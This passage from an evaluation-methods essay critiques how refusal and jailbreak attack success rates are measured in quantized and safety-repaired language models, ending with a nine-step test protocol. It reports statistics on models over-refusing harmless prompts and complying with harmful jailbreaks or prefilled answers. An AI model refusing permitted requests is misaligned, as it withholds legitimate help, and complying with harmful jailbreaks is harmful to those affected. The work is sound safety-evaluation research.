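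Their first phrase list found only a third of the refusals in a labelled sample of 90 answers. It missed refusals that were written with a curly apostrophe or came after a long introduction. The sample deliberately included many such cases, but even without them the list found only 60% of refusals. A corrected list found 80%. WildGuard, a trained classifier, found 95%, and about 83% of the answers it marked as refusals were actually refusals.

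A constant error rate would usually shrink a measured change without reversing it. The more serious problem is an error rate that differs between the models being compared. If a model truly refuses a share $\pi$ of requests, the measured share is

$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi),$$

where $s$ is the share of refusals that the detector finds and $c$ is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked.

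Suppose a quantized model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after a repair, and the refusal detector has no false positives. Before the repair, the model words its refusals in unusual ways, and the detector catches only 80% of them. After the repair, the model refuses in stock phrases, and the detector catches them all. The measured refusal rate rises from 64% to 80%, although the true rate has not changed.

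This could easily happen in practice. Kadadekar found that models that lost refusal also tended to start their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Training on the original model's refusals should bring back its usual openings. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents one repair method and uses a phrase list that includes "As an AI", which can also introduce a harmful answer.

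Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to correct their measurements across all eight models. With their corrected phrase list, they had measured a 4.7-point drop in refusal at 4 bits. They estimate that 2.6 points of this drop were new harmful answers, 1.0 were harmless answers that didn't refuse, and 1.1 were detector errors. The split is uncertain because it assumes that people would find the same share of answers harmful at every bit-width, among answers the automatic tools classify alike. The human sample was too small to test this assumption well.

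Trained judges make mistakes too. In Kaya's test, where the start of each answer was already written for the model, a language-model judge marked 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as harmful, compared with 38% in the human labels. The 128-token limit cut off many answers just after the model began to comply, and the judge often counted an answer as harmful only if the harmful content was there in full. The study's author assigned all the human labels, so they aren't a perfect standard either.

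### Incoherent answers

A badly damaged model may produce text that neither refuses nor helps. Scoring rules can count such text as safe or harmful, and either choice can distort the result.

On unsafe requests, 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%. But Agnihotri and colleagues also marked answers as incoherent when more than 30% of their three-word sequences were repeats, and the share of such answers rose from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore have been repetitive nonsense.

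Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar problem with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. After they tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions, it began to answer safety prompts with single letters, and Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. Other judges may label nonsense as harmless, as probably happened in Q-realign's W4A4 test.

A repair could lower the attack success rate (ASR) without teaching the model to refuse, either by making an incoherent model coherent again or by breaking the model. Counting incoherent answers as a separate category would reveal both cases.

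### Temperature, system prompts and repeated runs

A model that samples its output may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts didn't get the same label in every run.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows how often the label from a small number of runs matched the majority label from all five.

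| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

One run is usually enough at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. But many people use models at higher temperatures, so a repair tested only at 0 may look more reliable than it is. The effect of temperature also varies between models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-based models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no clear difference.

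With several answers per prompt, the scoring rule matters as well. Chen and colleagues describe generating 49 answers to each request with different sampling settings. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the average ASR would be 1%. But the chance of at least one harmful answer would be

$$1 - 0.99^{49} \approx 39\%.$$

Real answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the gap would usually be smaller. The average describes a typical answer, while the second figure is closer to what a persistent user could get.

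Label changes on individual prompts are poor evidence that refusal has been damaged or restored. Labels for Kaya's 8-bit models differed from those for the original models on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rate of harmful answers barely changed. Abbas and colleagues found that just reordering the prompts in a batch changed 35 of 520 labels for one model in the LLM.int8() format. In a related multiple-choice test, batching had almost no effect on their 4-bit NF4 models.

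System prompts can change the ASR as much as some repairs do, as PTST's safety prompt did in the Q-realign comparison. The original, quantized and repaired models therefore need the same system prompt, or the comparison will also measure the effect of the different prompts.

### Twelve answers out of 520

Q-resafe and plain DPO both reached an ASR of 2.4% on the 4-bit QLoRA model. If the test used 520 prompts, that is about 12 harmful answers. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a result:

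$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $p = 12/520$, $n = 520$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from 1.3% to 4.0%, or about 7 to 21 harmful answers. The published 2.4% is probably an average over several runs or based on a different number of prompts, because 12 harmful answers out of 520 would be 2.3% and 13 would be 2.5%.

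The test can therefore distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 2.4% from one of 42%, but not from one of 1.5%. Detecting that smaller difference with 80% probability would take about 3,700 prompts per model if each model answered a separate set. Even a model that gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have an underlying rate of about 0.6%.

Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. On 67 of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, only one of the two Llama versions complied. The original complied in 54 of these cases and the 4-bit version in 13. If rounding made no difference, the cases would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

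These calculations account only for variation from the choice of prompts. A second training run can produce a different patch, so a reliable result also needs several runs with different random seeds.

### Refusing harmless requests

A lower ASR can also come from over-refusal. Kaya tested for this with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The table gives the share that each 16-bit model refused and the change at 4 bits.

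| Model | XSTest, 16-bit | Change at 4 bits | Jailbreak style, 16-bit | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | −6.4 | 8.6% | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2% | −0.4 | 9.5% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | +1.2 | 21.0% | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer harmful jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Its odds of not complying rose by a factor of about 1.5 on the harmful prompts and 1.7 on the harmless ones, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts in that style, harmful or not. Testing with XSTest alone would have missed this. Kaya hadn't planned the jailbreak-style comparison in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

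Averages across models can hide large changes in individual models. For the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the average refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A model can also start refusing more safe prompts and complying with more unsafe ones at the same time. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports on ten models whose cache, which stores data about earlier text, was reduced to 2 bits while their weights were unchanged. The models refused 48% to 99% of the safe XSTest prompts and complied with 31% to 83% of the unsafe prompts they had previously refused. Quantizing the weights may have different effects, but a single refusal rate would be misleading in either case.

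None of these results comes from a repaired model, and neither the Q-resafe paper nor the Q-realign paper fills that gap.

### A test protocol

1. Test the original, the unrepaired quantized model and the repaired model on the same prompts, with the same system prompt and software. Use the low-bit version that people will run, because Kaya found that different 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently.
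2. Add several shuffled versions of the patch and one patch trained without refusals. Individual random changes moved Llama's compliance by up to 7 points.
3. Use harmful prompts that weren't in the training data, and include jailbreaks, answers already started and requests to deceive. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B changed only when its answer had been started for it, and deception was where Qwen3-4B lost most.
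4. Judge refusal and harm separately with a trained classifier, and have people label a sample from every model without knowing which model wrote each answer. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, detector errors accounted for about a quarter of the apparent loss of refusal.
5. Count incoherent answers separately. They made up 42% of the 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B's answers to unsafe requests.
6. Run each prompt once at temperature 0 and at least five times at the temperature people will use. At a temperature of 1.0, even three runs gave Larsen the wrong majority label for about 5% of prompts.
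7. Measure refusals of harmless requests with XSTest and with harmless prompts in jailbreak style, since the 4-bit Llama's over-refusal appeared only in the second set.
8. Repeat the training with several seeds, compare models prompt by prompt and publish the number of prompts with a 95% interval. Twelve harmful answers out of 520 fit any underlying rate from 1.3% to 4.0%.
9. Report helpfulness alongside refusal and never in place of it. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by 8.5 points in the same GPTQ version that lost 68 points of refusal.
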